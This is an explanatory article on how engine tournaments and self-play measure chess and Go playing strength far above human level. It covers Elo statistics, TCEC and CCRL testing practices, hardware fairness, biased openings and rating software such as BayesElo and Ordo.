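# Measuring playing strength far above human level with engine tournaments and self-play ratings

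## What a rating measures and how engines left the human scale

An engine is a program that plays a board game. The best chess engines have been stronger than any human player since about 2005, and the best Go engines since about 2017. Developers and users still want to know which engine is strongest, by how much, and whether a new version improves on the old one. Testers can no longer answer these questions with games against people, so they play engines against one another. Some run public tournaments such as the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Volunteer groups such as the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) run thousands of games and publish tables of the results. Developers of engines that learn by playing against themselves, called self-play, also use games between successive versions to track progress during training.

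Nearly all of them report strength as an Elo rating. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the system for human players. The United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and the World Chess Federation (FIDE) in 1970.

### The Elo model

Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. If player A's rating is D points above player B's, A's expected score per game is

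E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Rating difference D | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The formula is easier to use as a ratio. A's expected points divided by B's equal 10^(D/400), so every 400 rating points of difference multiply the ratio by ten. A player rated 400 above the opponent should score ten points for each one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 above should score a hundred.

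Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reduces the system to a single axiom, that a given difference in rating corresponds to a given expected share of the points. Players with equal ratings are interchangeable, so each must expect half the points, and any two opponents' expected shares must add up to one. The curve must also flatten out at the top, since nobody can score more than 100 percent. The rest of its shape is a matter of choice. Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game according to a normal distribution, and took the average as the player's strength. The US federation later replaced his curve with the logistic one given above. The two curves differ little near the middle, where a 200-point lead gives an expected score of 75 percent on the old curve and just under 76 percent on the new one.

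The model does not take the quality of the moves into account. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* explains that testers infer performance from wins, losses and draws against other players, and that this performance does not necessarily correlate with skill at solving test positions. The model also does not predict how often games end in draws. A player can have an expected score of 75 percent by winning three-quarters of the games and losing the rest, or by winning half and drawing the rest.

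Chess federations update ratings incrementally because people improve and decline. After an event, they compare a player's actual score with the score the formula predicts and change the rating by a fixed multiple of the difference. A given version of an engine on given hardware keeps the same strength, so testers can pool all its games and find the ratings that best fit the whole record.

### Differences, pools and anchors

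The formula depends only on the rating difference D, so adding 500 to every rating in a list changes none of the predictions. Game results therefore cannot show whether the original or the shifted list is right. With ten players, the games determine nine gaps between ratings, and the tenth number, such as one player's rating, has to be set some other way.

Testers set the zero point of a rating scale by choosing an anchor, a player or standard whose rating they set themselves. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) assigned a rating of 1000 to one of the built-in computer opponents in the video game StarCraft II and rated other programs relative to it. Choosing zero or a million instead would not have changed the forecasts.

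A rating also belongs to a pool, the set of players whose games against one another determine the ratings. If two groups of players never meet, all of one group's ratings can be shifted by the same amount and still fit the results, so only games between the groups can establish how far apart their ratings should be.

A rating such as 3700 therefore can't be interpreted as a measure of strength without knowing the pool and the anchor. For example, Stockfish, a free chess engine at or near the top of most lists, has very different ratings on different lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on a list for Fischer random chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in shuffled order, and 3829 on a list for Chess324, which uses a different set of shuffled starts. Schüle (2026), in *CEGT*, a list from another group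 of testers, had rated the same version at 3612 in February. The stated margins of error on the three figures range from 5 to 11 points, so chance does not explain the spread. Subtracting the lowest figure from the highest and applying the formula would wrongly predict that Stockfish 18 should score 94 percent against itself.

The gaps between engines within each list are much steadier. Stockfish 18 stood 95 points above an older engine, Dragon 3.3, on both CCRL lists. It led another engine, Berserk 14, by 53 points on the first and 65 on the second. The games measured these gaps, although the gaps too hold only for the conditions the testers used.

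### Why lopsided matches say little

Suppose that two players meet in n games and the stronger one scores a share p of the points. Turning the formula round gives an estimate of the gap:

D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

The estimate carries an error because n games are only a sample. Leaving draws aside, the standard error of the share p is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. A small change in p moves D by 174/(p(1 − p)) times as much, where 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of ten. Multiplying the two gives

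standard error of D ≈ 174 / √(n p (1 − p))

The product p(1 − p) is largest when the players are equal and shrinks towards zero as the match becomes one-sided. To measure the rating gap to within 50 points either way with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 190 games when the players are equal, about 250 when the gap is 200 points, about 560 at 400 points, and about 4,700 at 800 points. Draws reduce these numbers, often by a lot when the players are close, and rating software accounts for them.

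A single result shifts the estimated rating gap more when one player is much stronger. In a hundred games between equals, changing one win into a loss shifts the estimate by about 7 points. If the score is 99 to 1, the same change cuts the estimated gap from about 800 points to about 680. A crash or a loss on time could cause that drop, though it would be little evidence of how well either player plays chess.

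The choice of curve also begins to matter. FIDE still uses a table derived from Elo's normal distribution, which converts a 99 percent score into a 677-point rating gap. The logistic formula gives 798. Unlimited games would remove the sampling error but not this 121-point difference, which comes from an assumption about the far end of the curve.

When one side wins every game, p equals one and the estimate has no finite value. FIDE's table lists a perfect score as a difference of 800 points by convention. Mathieu and colleagues treat this case as a limit of the method, because a program that beats every reference opponent every time has an infinite rating, and researchers have to add stronger opponents to measure further progress. In tests that the AI company DeepMind published in January 2016, the single-machine version of its program AlphaGo came close to this limit, winning 494 of 495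 games against other Go programs. If those opponents are treated as one player, the result implies a gap of about 1,080 points. The gap would have been about 960 points with one more loss and infinite with no losses.

A result of 100 to 0 sets a lower limit on the rating gap, because a gap of less than about 600 points would produce that result less than one time in twenty. But gaps of 600, 1,000 and 3,000 points are all compatible with that result.

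This arithmetic is the main reason people make a poor yardstick for engines. An engine rated 800 points above a grandmaster should score 99.0 percent against that player, and an engine rated 1,000 points above should score 99.7 percent. To tell the two engines apart with reasonable confidence, a tester would need each to play something like a thousand games against the grandmaster. If the engines played each other instead, the stronger one should score 76 percent, and fifteen or twenty games would usually be enough to show which is better.

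### How human opponents dropped out

For most of the history of computer chess, people were stronger than machines, and programmers wanted to know how high their machines would rate on the human scale, where 2200 is roughly a master and 2500 a grandmaster. They rarely had the chance to find out. David Levy, an International Master with a FIDE rating of 2380 in 1971, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. A decade after he won, Deep Thought became the first machine to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in regulation play.

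Between such events programmers used self-play. Ken Thompson played versions of his machine Belle against each other at different search depths, measured in plies (moves by one side), and converted the scores into Elo differences. According to Regan, Thompson found a steady gain of about 200 points for each extra ply. In a later experiment, he and Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. These experiments measure rating gaps between versions of one program, and projecting them onto the human scale is guesswork. Around 1990 a team led by Hans Berliner concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not reach world championship level in the foreseeable future. The builders of Deep Thought projected a rating of 3400 for a machine that searched deeply enough. Regan places Deep Thought's successor, IBM's Deep Blue, between the two forecasts.

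Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. The score corresponds to a lead of about 60 rating points, but with six games, three of them drawn, the uncertainty is roughly 200 points in either direction. The match did not establish that Deep Blue was the better player, and IBM declined a rematch and dismantled the machine. Commercial programs drew matches with top grandmasters in 2002 and 2003: Deep Fritz with Vladimir Kramnik, and Deep Junior and then X3D Fritz with Kasparov.

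Engines pulled ahead of the best humans soon afterwards. In 2005 Hydra, a 64-processor machine, beat Michael Adams, then seventh in the world, by 5½ to ½. That November Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in a team event in Bilbao, the last known human win against a top engine under normal tournament conditions. At the end of 2006 Kramnik, by then the undisputed world champion, lost to Deep Fritz by 4 to 2 without winning a game, and no major match on level terms followed. In 2009 an engine running on a mobile phone scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires.

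Regan counts only some low hundreds of notable games between people and computers under standard conditions in forty years, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine. The US federation calls a rating provisional until it rests on more than 25 games, so none of the famous machines earned an established rating from these games by that standard. These games are also the only link between the human and computer rating pools, since games between computers "do not connect into the human rating system", as Regan puts it.

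Kramnik's defeat corresponds to a lead of about 120 points for the engine and Adams's to about 420, both with wide margins of error. Engines have improved in the twenty years since, and testers have recorded nearly all of that progress in engine pools, apart from some games in which the engine gives its human opponent a handicap. The highest FIDE rating that any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. The 947-point difference between this and Stockfish's 3829 is not a reliable measure of the gap in strength, because the two ratings come from different pools and few games connect them.

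Go engines left the human scale in less than two years. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5 to 0 in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading players of his generation, 4 to 1 in March 2016. Lee's one win kept the estimate of the rating gap finite. In January 2017, AlphaGo Master played 60 online games against top professionals and won them all. If we treat the professionals as a single opponent, the sweep implies a rating gap of at least about 500 points but sets no upper limit.

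*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes DeepMind's next program, which learned Go from self-play alone. After three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Like the 60 wins, a result without losses gives no finite estimate of the rating difference. After 40 days it beat Master by 89 games to 11, and because it lost some games, its lead can be estimated at about 360 points, give or take 110. DeepMind's chart puts AlphaGo Zero above 5,000, Master at about 4,800 and the version that beat Lee at about 3,700. People had played the two older programs, but AlphaGo Zero's lead over Master was measured only in games between programs.

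Anyone who knows the rules can still check who won a game between two such engines, by recognizing checkmate in chess or counting territory in Go. But even the best human players can no longer score enough points against either engine to show which is stronger, or reliably tell which side is playing better by watching the game. What, then, does a 100-point rating difference between the engines still measure?

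## Setting up the contest: hardware, time, openings and opponents

A 100-point rating difference between two engines predicts how they will score with the hardware, thinking time, starting positions and mix of opponents that the testers chose. Each of these choices can widen or narrow the gap, and some can reverse the order of the two engines. TCEC plays a small number of long games on powerful machines to find a champion, while CCRL's volunteers play huge numbers of shorter games on their own computers to place thousands of programs on one scale.

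### TCEC's divisions and Superfinal

In TCEC, engines win promotion from one division to the next, and the top two in the Premier Division play a 100-game match, the Superfinal. Under the rules TCEC published around Season 14 (winter 2018–19), thinking time rose with each stage, from 30 minutes per engine plus 10 seconds a move in the lower divisions to 120 minutes plus 15 seconds a move in the Superfinal. The organisers switched off the engines' own opening books (stored libraries of opening moves) and did not let an engine calculate during its opponent's turn.

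Stockfish won Season 28, which ended in September 2025, by beating Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess from self-play, 57.5 to 42.5. It won 36 games, lost 21 and drew 43. In Season 29, from January to April 2026, it beat a newcomer, Reckless, 59 to 41, with 41 wins, 23 losses and 36 draws. Chessdom, a chess news site, counts the Season 29 win as Stockfish's twelfth season title in a row. The two scores correspond to Elo leads of about 53 and 63 points, not accounting for the margin of error.

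Each Superfinal measures the gap between two engines, and a much smaller set of games decides which two. In Season 28 every engine played 56 games in the Premier Division. Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday* reports that Leela took second place by winning the last game of the division against its direct rival, Integral. A season later Leela scored 50 percent against Stockfish in the Premier Division but did not reach the final. Uski (2026) pointed this out in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, and another forum member, Uri Blass, replied that the division has too few games for the result to be meaningful. Blass found that Leela had scored between 41.5 and 48 in the six previous finals, all of which it lost to Stockfish. Reckless scored 41 in its final, just below that range, so its place there is weak evidence that it was the second-best engine.

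The average game in the Season 27 Superfinal lasted 4 hours and 22 minutes, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) on My TCEC Experience, a blog that follows the event. At that length, 100 games played one after another take 18 days. To save time, TCEC stops a game once both engines' evaluations agree on the result. An evaluation is an engine's estimate of who stands better, traditionally measured in pawns. Under the Season 14 rules, a game counted as a draw if, from move 35 on, both evaluations stayed within 0.08 of zero for five moves without a capture or pawn move. In Season 27 the draw rule ended 44 percent of the games. However, both engines can make the same mistake. In game 94 of the Season 26 final, Stockfish won an ending that both engines had evaluated as a draw at move 90, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 26 superfinal statistics* (2024).

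Technical failures also affect the score. In game 43 of the Season 28 final, Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a software bug. Under TCEC's rules, such a loss counts in the match but not in the rating calculation. Had the game been drawn, Stockfish would have won 57 to 43, and its Elo lead would have been about 4 points smaller.

### CCRL's volunteer lists

CCRL does not name a champion, and its testers spread their games across many pairs of engines. The standard match for its main list is 30 games per pair. Testers play 60 for pairings of special interest and rarely go beyond 100, because too many games between the same two engines could distort the ratings. They avoid pairing engines whose ratings differ by an estimated 400 points or more, a gap at which the stronger engine would win nearly every game. Within these limits, each tester chooses the engines and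 the format. Many run "gauntlets", in which one new engine plays a series of established ones.

CCRL also publishes a Blitz list, for fast games. On 16 May 2026 CCRL (2026) calculated it from 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs. These were the top six, counting only the best version of each engine:

| Engine | Rating | Margin of error | Games | Share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | ±10 | 3,086 | 74.8% |
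| Torch v4 | 3785 | ±14 | 1,210 | 79.5% |
| Obsidian 16.0 | 3778 | ±13 | 1,679 | 80.2% |
| PlentyChess 6.0.2 | 3775 | ±13 | 1,716 | 82.0% |
| Berserk 20250606 | 3766 | ±14 | 1,208 | 83.7% |
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 3766 | ±13 | 1,590 | 89.9% |

Only 26 points separate first place from sixth. Stockfish led Reckless by 63 points in TCEC's Season 29 final. The two events used different engine versions, machines and time limits, so there is no reason to expect the figures to match. But the largest difference in design is the positions from which the games start.

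### Making different computers comparable

CCRL's testers own different computers, and a fixed time limit would let an engine calculate far more on a fast machine than on a slow one. The group therefore defines its limits on a reference processor, the Intel i7-4770K. On that chip, the main list allows 40 moves in 15 minutes, and the Blitz list allows 2 minutes for the game plus 1 second a move. Each tester runs Stockfish 10 as a speed test and adjusts the time limit to suit the machine.

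Kirill Kryukov, who wrote the scripts behind the CCRL lists, gave a worked example for an earlier version of this procedure, which used the engine Crafty for the speed test. The reference computer finished the test in 48 seconds, and games on it were played at 40 moves in 40 minutes. A computer that took 55 seconds was slower by a factor of 55/48, so its owner would allow 40 × 55/48, or about 46, minutes for 40 moves. An engine would then examine roughly the same number of positions per move on both computers.

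This works as long as other engines speed up and slow down with the hardware in the same way as the test program. Stockfish 10 dates from 2018, before Stockfish and most of its rivals began to evaluate positions with small neural networks. A machine that is especially fast at neural-network arithmetic may let the newer engines search more than the speed test suggests.

The procedure also doesn't correct for engines that use several processors at once. Kryukov considers that ability part of an engine's strength and thinks the rating should reflect it. On the Blitz list, Stockfish 17.1 ran on eight processors and Reckless 0.9.0 on one, so part of the 26-point gap between them comes from the extra processors.

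The amount of time matters even when both sides get the same. With more time, both engines make fewer losing mistakes, more games end in draws, and the score moves towards 50 percent. An improvement of 20 Elo points in two-minute games can therefore be smaller in two-hour games, even though the program is the same. A contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws* recommended a rating that counts only wins and losses, partly because its gaps do not shrink at longer time limits as Elo gaps do.

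### Processors against graphics cards

Stockfish runs on a computer's central processor (CPU), while Leela needs a graphics card (GPU), a chip that does many simple calculations in parallel, to run its much larger neural network at a useful speed. A CPU speed test doesn't measure the graphics card's speed, so a tester who wants to match the two engines has to decide how much CPU power to treat as equal to a given amount of GPU power.

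In Season 14, TCEC ran conventional engines on a server with 44 processor cores and neural-network engines on a separate machine with two high-end graphics cards. The 2023 World Chess Software Championship was less fair, even though all engines had to use the same computer, because that computer combined a good eight-core processor with a very basic graphics card. *The future of computer chess tournaments*, a report on the event, says that this put the GPU engine Stoofvlees at a disadvantage. Stoofvlees lost both its games to Fritz, and every other game in the championship was a draw.

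Testers argued again about fair hardware in February 2026, after Schröder (2026), in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, defended a match between Stockfish on a single processor core and Leela with a whole graphics card. Andreas Matthies, who develops the engine RubiChess, calculated that one core of a €1,000 16-core processor is worth about €62.50, while Leela had a similar share of the processor plus a card costing more than €1,000. Jonathan Rosenthal, who develops another engine, doubted that any fair configuration exists. Schröder agreed, and asked which side had better hardware in TCEC's finals between Stockfish and Leela.

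Price and electricity consumption are both definite standards for equalizing hardware, but they would give different matches and possibly different winners. Leela's gap to Stockfish varies widely between rating lists. On CCRL's Blitz list of May 2026, an older Leela version running on a 2018 graphics card shares 32nd place, 89 points behind Stockfish 17.1. On the list for Fischer random chess that Banks posted in September, a newer version on a newer card is only 13 points behind Stockfish 18, which is within the margin of error. The version, the card and the starting positions all changed between the two lists, so we cannot tell from the ratings how much each contributed.

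A similar problem arises when comparing two versions of one program. KataGo, a free Go engine that volunteers train through self-play, uses neural networks of various sizes. Its developers compare them at equal "visits", so each network evaluates about the same number of positions per move. Visits are easy to control when the games run on hundreds of volunteers' machines. But a larger network takes longer per visit, so this method gives it more computing time. According to KataGo's site, each doubling of speed is worth roughly 150 to 250 Elo points.

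Suppose that a large network leads a small one by 200 points at equal visits but runs at half the speed. At equal time the small network gets twice as many visits, worth 150 to 250 points. The large network's lead is then between 50 and minus 50 points, and the tester can no longer tell which is better. A comparison at equal visits can also understate progress. In January 2023 KataGo's developers introduced a network about as strong as their largest earlier ones but faster to run. Testing it at equal visits would have shown almost no progress, though users with a fixed amount of time per move would have gained a good deal of strength.

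A test at equal visits is right for a developer who wants to know how well a network judges positions, but a user who wants the best move within ten seconds needs a test at equal time, on hardware like their own.

### Why strong engines draw from level positions

White's first-move advantage is small. TCEC's guide to its openings puts it at +0.15 to +0.20 on a traditional engine's scale, while a side usually needs around 1.00 before a win becomes as likely as a draw. Scales differ between engines, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is wide enough that a player can make small errors and still draw. Weak engines often exceed this margin, but the best ones seldom do at long time limits, and TCEC expects close to 90 percent draws when two of them start from unbiased positions.

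The testers for CCRL's Blitz list use general opening books of at most 12 moves per side, not tuned to any engine. They have never agreed on a single book because members of such a large team have different preferences. On this list, stronger engines draw more of their games against opponents of about their own strength. Ruffian, rated 2625, drew 26 percent of such games, Crafty (2973) drew 31 percent, Shredder 13 (3283) drew 48 percent, and Houdini 6 (3520) drew 59 percent. Reckless, near the top of the list, drew 90 percent. The average for the whole list, 45.9 percent, is therefore a poor estimate of the draw rate at either end.

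Engines that choose their own openings draw even more. At the 2023 world championships, programs could use their own opening books, and the report on the event concluded that nearly all games would end in draws unless one side had much weaker hardware. In the open-hardware championship, Jonny ran on a cluster of 100 computers with 32 cores each and drew every game. In the speed championship, bugs and operator mistakes caused most of the decisive results. The organisers then held a playoff from positions selected in advance, and four of the twelve games were won on the board.

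Engines also tend to repeat the same openings. In a 100-game test between leading engines without prescribed openings, TCEC found that 88 games fell into just five of the categories used to classify chess openings. Games this similar provide much less information than the same number of varied games.

TCEC gives the example of a 100-game match with 95 draws. One engine may become champion by three wins to two, which is little better than a coin toss.

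### Biased openings and game pairs

TCEC's remedy is the biased opening, a prescribed starting position that favours one side. Both engines then play the position from both sides, and these two games form a game pair. The advantage of the better side cancels out within the pair, so an engine gains only by winning a position that its opponent failed to win, or by saving one that its opponent lost. The organisers increase the bias as the engines get stronger:

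| Stage | Bias | Usual evaluation at the end of the prescribed moves |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying League and League 2 | none | near level |
| League 1 | low to moderate | 0.40 to 0.65 |
| Premier Division | moderate to high | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Superfinal | high to very high | sometimes above 1.00 |

These figures come from TCEC's guide, and the organisers have since gone further. Jeroen Noomen, who chooses the Superfinal openings, explained his method for Season 28 in Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025). Stockfish and Leela each analysed every candidate position for seven to ten minutes on a very fast computer. Noomen then picked 50 lines, most with evaluations between 0.90 and 1.10, "on the edge of a win and a draw". Many came from famous grandmasters' games, and others from the Unbalanced Human Openings, a public collection by the tester Stefan Pohl. One weakness of the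 method is that the two finalists' own evaluations helped determine which positions counted as borderline.

Openings on the edge between a draw and a win are the best place to start because they separate nearly equal engines most often. Suppose the favoured side wins with probability p and otherwise draws. A pair of games separates the engines only if exactly one game has a winner, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). If p is 50 percent, half of the pairs separate the engines. If p is 5 percent, fewer than one pair in ten does, because nearly all games are draws. The proportion is the same if p is 95 percent, because each engine usually wins with the favoured side.

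Players call an opening "busted" when one side is lost in it no matter who plays that side. A contributor to the forum thread *Komodo strikes first at the TCEC Superfinal* used the word about a game that Komodo was winning with White against Stockfish. If Stockfish also won with White in the return game, the opening was busted for Black and neither engine had gained anything; otherwise, Komodo had outplayed Stockfish.

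However, two White wins do not prove that an opening is lost for Black. In the Season 19 Superfinal, Stockfish and Leela each won with White from a dubious line of the King's Gambit in which Black brings the queen out on move two. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* points out that a version of Stockfish had drawn the same line as Black in an earlier match.

A match can look different when results are counted by pairs of games. Stockfish lost nine games to KomodoDragon in the Season 22 Superfinal, yet Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points* called it undefeated because it won the return game every time. The pair results for Season 28 can be worked out from My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Stockfish won 19 pairs and Leela won 5. In 16 pairs each engine won once, and in the remaining 10 both games were draws.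 So 32 of the 57 decisive games cancelled out, and the other 25, including the game that Leela lost on time, determined the result.

The growing bias explains why draws have become less common in TCEC's Superfinals. Stockfish's Season 16 final, in 2019, had 81 draws, compared with 63 in Season 22, 52 in Season 26 and 36 in Season 29. Draws should have become more common over these years, because the engines improved and TCEC moved to much faster hardware for Season 28. The person who selects the openings now largely determines a Superfinal's draw rate. The organisers' guide set a target of 65 to 80 percent, and every final since Season 22 has been below it.

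### Whether skewed positions measure skill

Some followers of engine chess object to using special openings to reduce draws. Ansari, in *Komodo strikes first at the TCEC Superfinal*, quotes a forum member who saw nothing wrong with 93 percent draws between engines of nearly equal strength and asked of such openings, "wouldn't it be just the openings talking rather than the engines?" TCEC's organisers admit that few engines would enter most of these positions by choice. An engine could in principle be better at exploiting an advantage of 1.00, and at defending against one, without being better at ordinary chess.

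TCEC replies that the normal starting position is only one of many thousands that can test an engine, and that a champion should be able to handle a wide variety of them. The organisers add that the more pairs one engine wins outright, the less likely it is that chance decided the title. This second argument is sound, but it concerns only how reliably a match ranks two engines in the chosen positions. It doesn't answer the objection that the choice of positions might itself affect the ranking.

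Some evidence suggests that the order at the top does not depend on the opening bias. Stockfish wins TCEC and also leads CCRL's Blitz list, where the testers use ordinary opening books. Pohl (2025) tested a related question by separating the games an engine started with the advantage from those it had to defend. A recent Stockfish version scored about 93 percent of the points with the advantage and 43 percent without it, while Torch scored 86 and 37 percent. The top three engines finished in the same order in both sets of games, so attacking and defending skill seem to go together, at least among these engines.

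The size of the measured gap may depend on how biased the openings are. For the Season 20 Superfinal, Noomen arranged the openings in order of increasing bias. Sadler reports in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* that Stockfish and Leela had five wins each after 70 games, and that Stockfish then won the last 30 by nine wins to three. Taken separately, the first part of the match gives a rating gap of zero and the second a gap of about 70 points. With only twelve decisive games in the second part, chance may have produced some of the difference. But the Season 19 final was also level as late as game 51, before the openings became more unbalanced and Stockfish won more of its superior positions than Leela did.

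The draw rate alone limits how large a rating gap can appear. If 90 percent of games are draws and the stronger engine wins all the rest, it scores 55 percent, a lead of only 35 Elo points. Stockfish could not have led Leela by 53 points in Season 28 if that many games had been drawn.

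## From game results to ratings with error bars

The Elo formula converts the score of a match between two engines into a rating gap. Rating the engines on a list such as CCRL's is harder, because there are thousands of them and most pairs have never played each other. The testers use software that looks for the set of ratings, one per engine, that best fits all the games. It also estimates how far luck could have shifted each rating.

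### Fitting ratings to a table of results

Most of this software builds on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model assigns each player a positive number as its strength, and A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. An engine with strength 3 beats an engine with strength 1 in three games out of four. Taking 400 times the base-ten logarithm of each strength turns this into the Elo formula, and the ratio of 3 to 1 becomes a gap of 191 points.

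Testers usually estimate the ratings by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of ratings, the model gives a probability for each result in the table, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole table. The software adjusts the ratings until this product is as large as possible. If a draw counts as half a win and half a loss, the best-fitting ratings make each engine's expected score equal its actual score.

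Suppose A scores 64 out of 100 against B, and B scores 64 out of 100 against C. Each result suggests a gap of 100 rating points, so A should be 200 points above C and score 76 out of 100 against it. If A scores only 70, no set of three ratings reproduces all three results. The best fit puts A 83 points above B and B 83 above C. With these ratings, A should score 61.7 against B and 72.3 against C, which adds up to 134, A's actual total.

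The method gives finite ratings only if, for every way of dividing the engines into two groups, some engine in each group has taken points from an engine in the other. Otherwise the fit keeps improving as one group's ratings rise without limit. In Shawul's forum thread *best way to determine elos of a group*, Percival Tiglao quotes a version of this condition from a statistics textbook.

The software fits all the games together, so an engine's rating can change even when it hasn't played. In January 2026, Leela's rating fell from 3830.6 to 3823.8 over three tables in *Diary STC rating list* (Schröder, 2026), although Leela's record stayed at the same 3,000 games. New games by other engines had shifted the list, but Leela's lead over that month's version of Stockfish stayed between 16.6 and 18.6 points.

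### How BayesElo and Ordo differ

CCRL calculates its lists with BayesElo, a free program by the computer scientist Rémi Coulom. His *Bayesian Elo Rating* compares it with an older program, EloStat, which treated all of an engine's opponents as a single opponent with their average rating. In one example, A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. EloStat put B 218 points above C, although their only game was a draw. BayesElo put C 16 points above B because C had drawn with Black.

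The main alternative is Ordo, which calculates ratings from all results at once (Ballicora, 2015, *ORDO*). It starts with a guess for every rating and improves the guesses until they settle (*Exact Ratings for Everyone on Lichess*). The user can set the pool's average rating, which defaults to 2300, or choose one engine as the anchor.

BayesElo also uses a prior, a starting assumption that engines are probably close in strength. By default, the prior has about the same effect as adding two draws. BayesElo estimates a gap of 82 points after a single win and 338 points after ten wins out of ten. Maximum likelihood without a prior would give an infinite gap in both cases. The prior matters less as games accumulate, and it has almost no effect on a list where each engine has played hundreds of games.

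The two programs also treat draws differently, and this matters much more. Ordo counts a draw as half a point, so only the score affects the ratings. BayesElo calculates separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. If A's rating is D points above B's, then, leaving aside the advantage of playing White,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − D)/400))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d + D)/400))

and the remaining probability goes to a draw. Coulom calls the number d eloDraw. The larger it is, the more draws the model predicts. In this model draws are most frequent between equal engines, so each draw is evidence that the two engines are close.

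The same score can give different rating gaps depending on the rating program. Kaufman (2021), in *BayesianElo or Ordo ?*, asked what the gap would be if one engine scored 76 percent over a very large number of games. Ordo gives 200 points regardless of the mix of wins, draws and losses. Another forum member tried BayesElo with 52 percent wins, 48 percent draws and no losses, and got about 160.

A higher match score can even give a smaller rating gap. In *CCRL 40/4 lists updated (28th July 2012)*, Uri Blass compared two matches from CCRL's Fischer random list. Chiron's 64.5 to 35.5 win over Deep Sjeng, with 29 draws, corresponded to a gap of 103 points. Critter's 65.5 to 34.5 win over Stockfish, with 43 draws, corresponded to 96.

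Some testers like BayesElo's cautious estimates, and its use of draws is reasonable if draws show that two engines are close in strength. But people reading a rating list usually apply the Elo formula to the gaps between engines, and Ordo is safer for that because its gaps correspond to scores regardless of how many games are drawn.

### The dispute over CCRL's draw setting

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, raised the issue with CCRL in April 2023. CCRL's list seemed to show no progress among the top engines, while the list from CEGT, which uses Ordo, did. Kaufman suspected that the value of eloDraw was the cause. CCRL was using BayesElo's default of 97.3, which Coulom had estimated from 29,610 games in WBEC, an amateur tournament series, when engines were much weaker and drew less often.

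With its draw parameter set to 97.3, the model predicts that equal engines draw 27 percent of their games. CCRL's games contained far more draws than that. Because the model predicts fewer draws as the rating gap grows, the best fit accounts for the extra draws by narrowing the gaps between engines across the whole list.

A CCRL tester recalculated the main list with eloDraw at 150, and Szots posted the results in *CCRL question re bayeselo*. Using the same games, the gap between the top and bottom engines grew from 2,156 points to 2,293, or about 6 percent. The gap between two versions of the engine Dragon hardly changed, from 20 points to 21.

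CCRL had already encountered this problem in 2012, when Adam Hair, then one of its testers, reported in *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)* that estimating eloDraw from CCRL's own games widened the main list from 1,392 points to 1,498. Reducing the prior almost to zero widened it by only 8 points. CCRL recalculated its lists that July, but by 2023 it was using the default again.

The thread resumed in January 2024. Modern Times (2024), the forum name of a CCRL tester, ran the main list's games through Ordo, which estimated that equal engines drew 49.6 percent of the time. BayesElo, left to estimate eloDraw from the same games, arrived at 194. The values that testers considered over the years imply very different draw rates:

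| eloDraw | Origin | Draws between equal engines |
|---|---|---|
| 97.3 | BayesElo's default | 27% |
| 137 | CCRL's main list, 2012 | 38% |
| 150 | Kaufman's suggestion, 2023 | 41% |
| 194 | CCRL's main list, 2024 | 51% |

That month CCRL recalculated all its lists with values estimated from its own games, and the spread became similar to Ordo's. Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, noticed that his engine Rustic had dropped from an expected 2170 to about 2050. Other engines below 2400 had also lost 100 points or more, and Stockfish seemed to have gained about 50.

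The new setting fits the list better on average, but no single value can fit all of it. Michel Van den Bergh, a mathematician who has worked on Stockfish's testing methods, objected that BayesElo's draw rate depends only on the difference in strength between two engines, not on how strong they both are. On CCRL's Blitz list, Ruffian draws 26 percent of its games against similar opponents, which requires an eloDraw of about 92, while Reckless draws 90 percent, which requires about 511. Kaufman therefore expects BayesElo to keep compressing rating differences at the top of the list and expanding them at the bottom.

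One remedy is to let eloDraw rise with the average rating of the two players. Daniel Shawul tried this in 2012 and found that it fitted some collections of games better, but his program often failed to converge on the larger ones.

### An error bar for the Season 28 final

The rating difference between just two engines is simple enough to calculate by hand. In TCEC's Season 28 final, Stockfish had 36 wins, 21 losses and 43 draws against Leela, which corresponds to a lead of 52.5 Elo points.

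To find out how much luck could have affected this, start by treating the 100 games as independent. Stockfish's average was 0.575 points per game. The variance is the average squared distance of the results from that figure:

(36 × 0.425² + 43 × 0.075² + 21 × 0.575²) / 100 = 0.137

The standard error of the score is the square root of 0.137/100, or 0.037. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 50.2 to 64.8 percent. In Elo, that is a lead of between 2 and 106 points. By this calculation, the match result is only just enough to show that Stockfish is the stronger engine.

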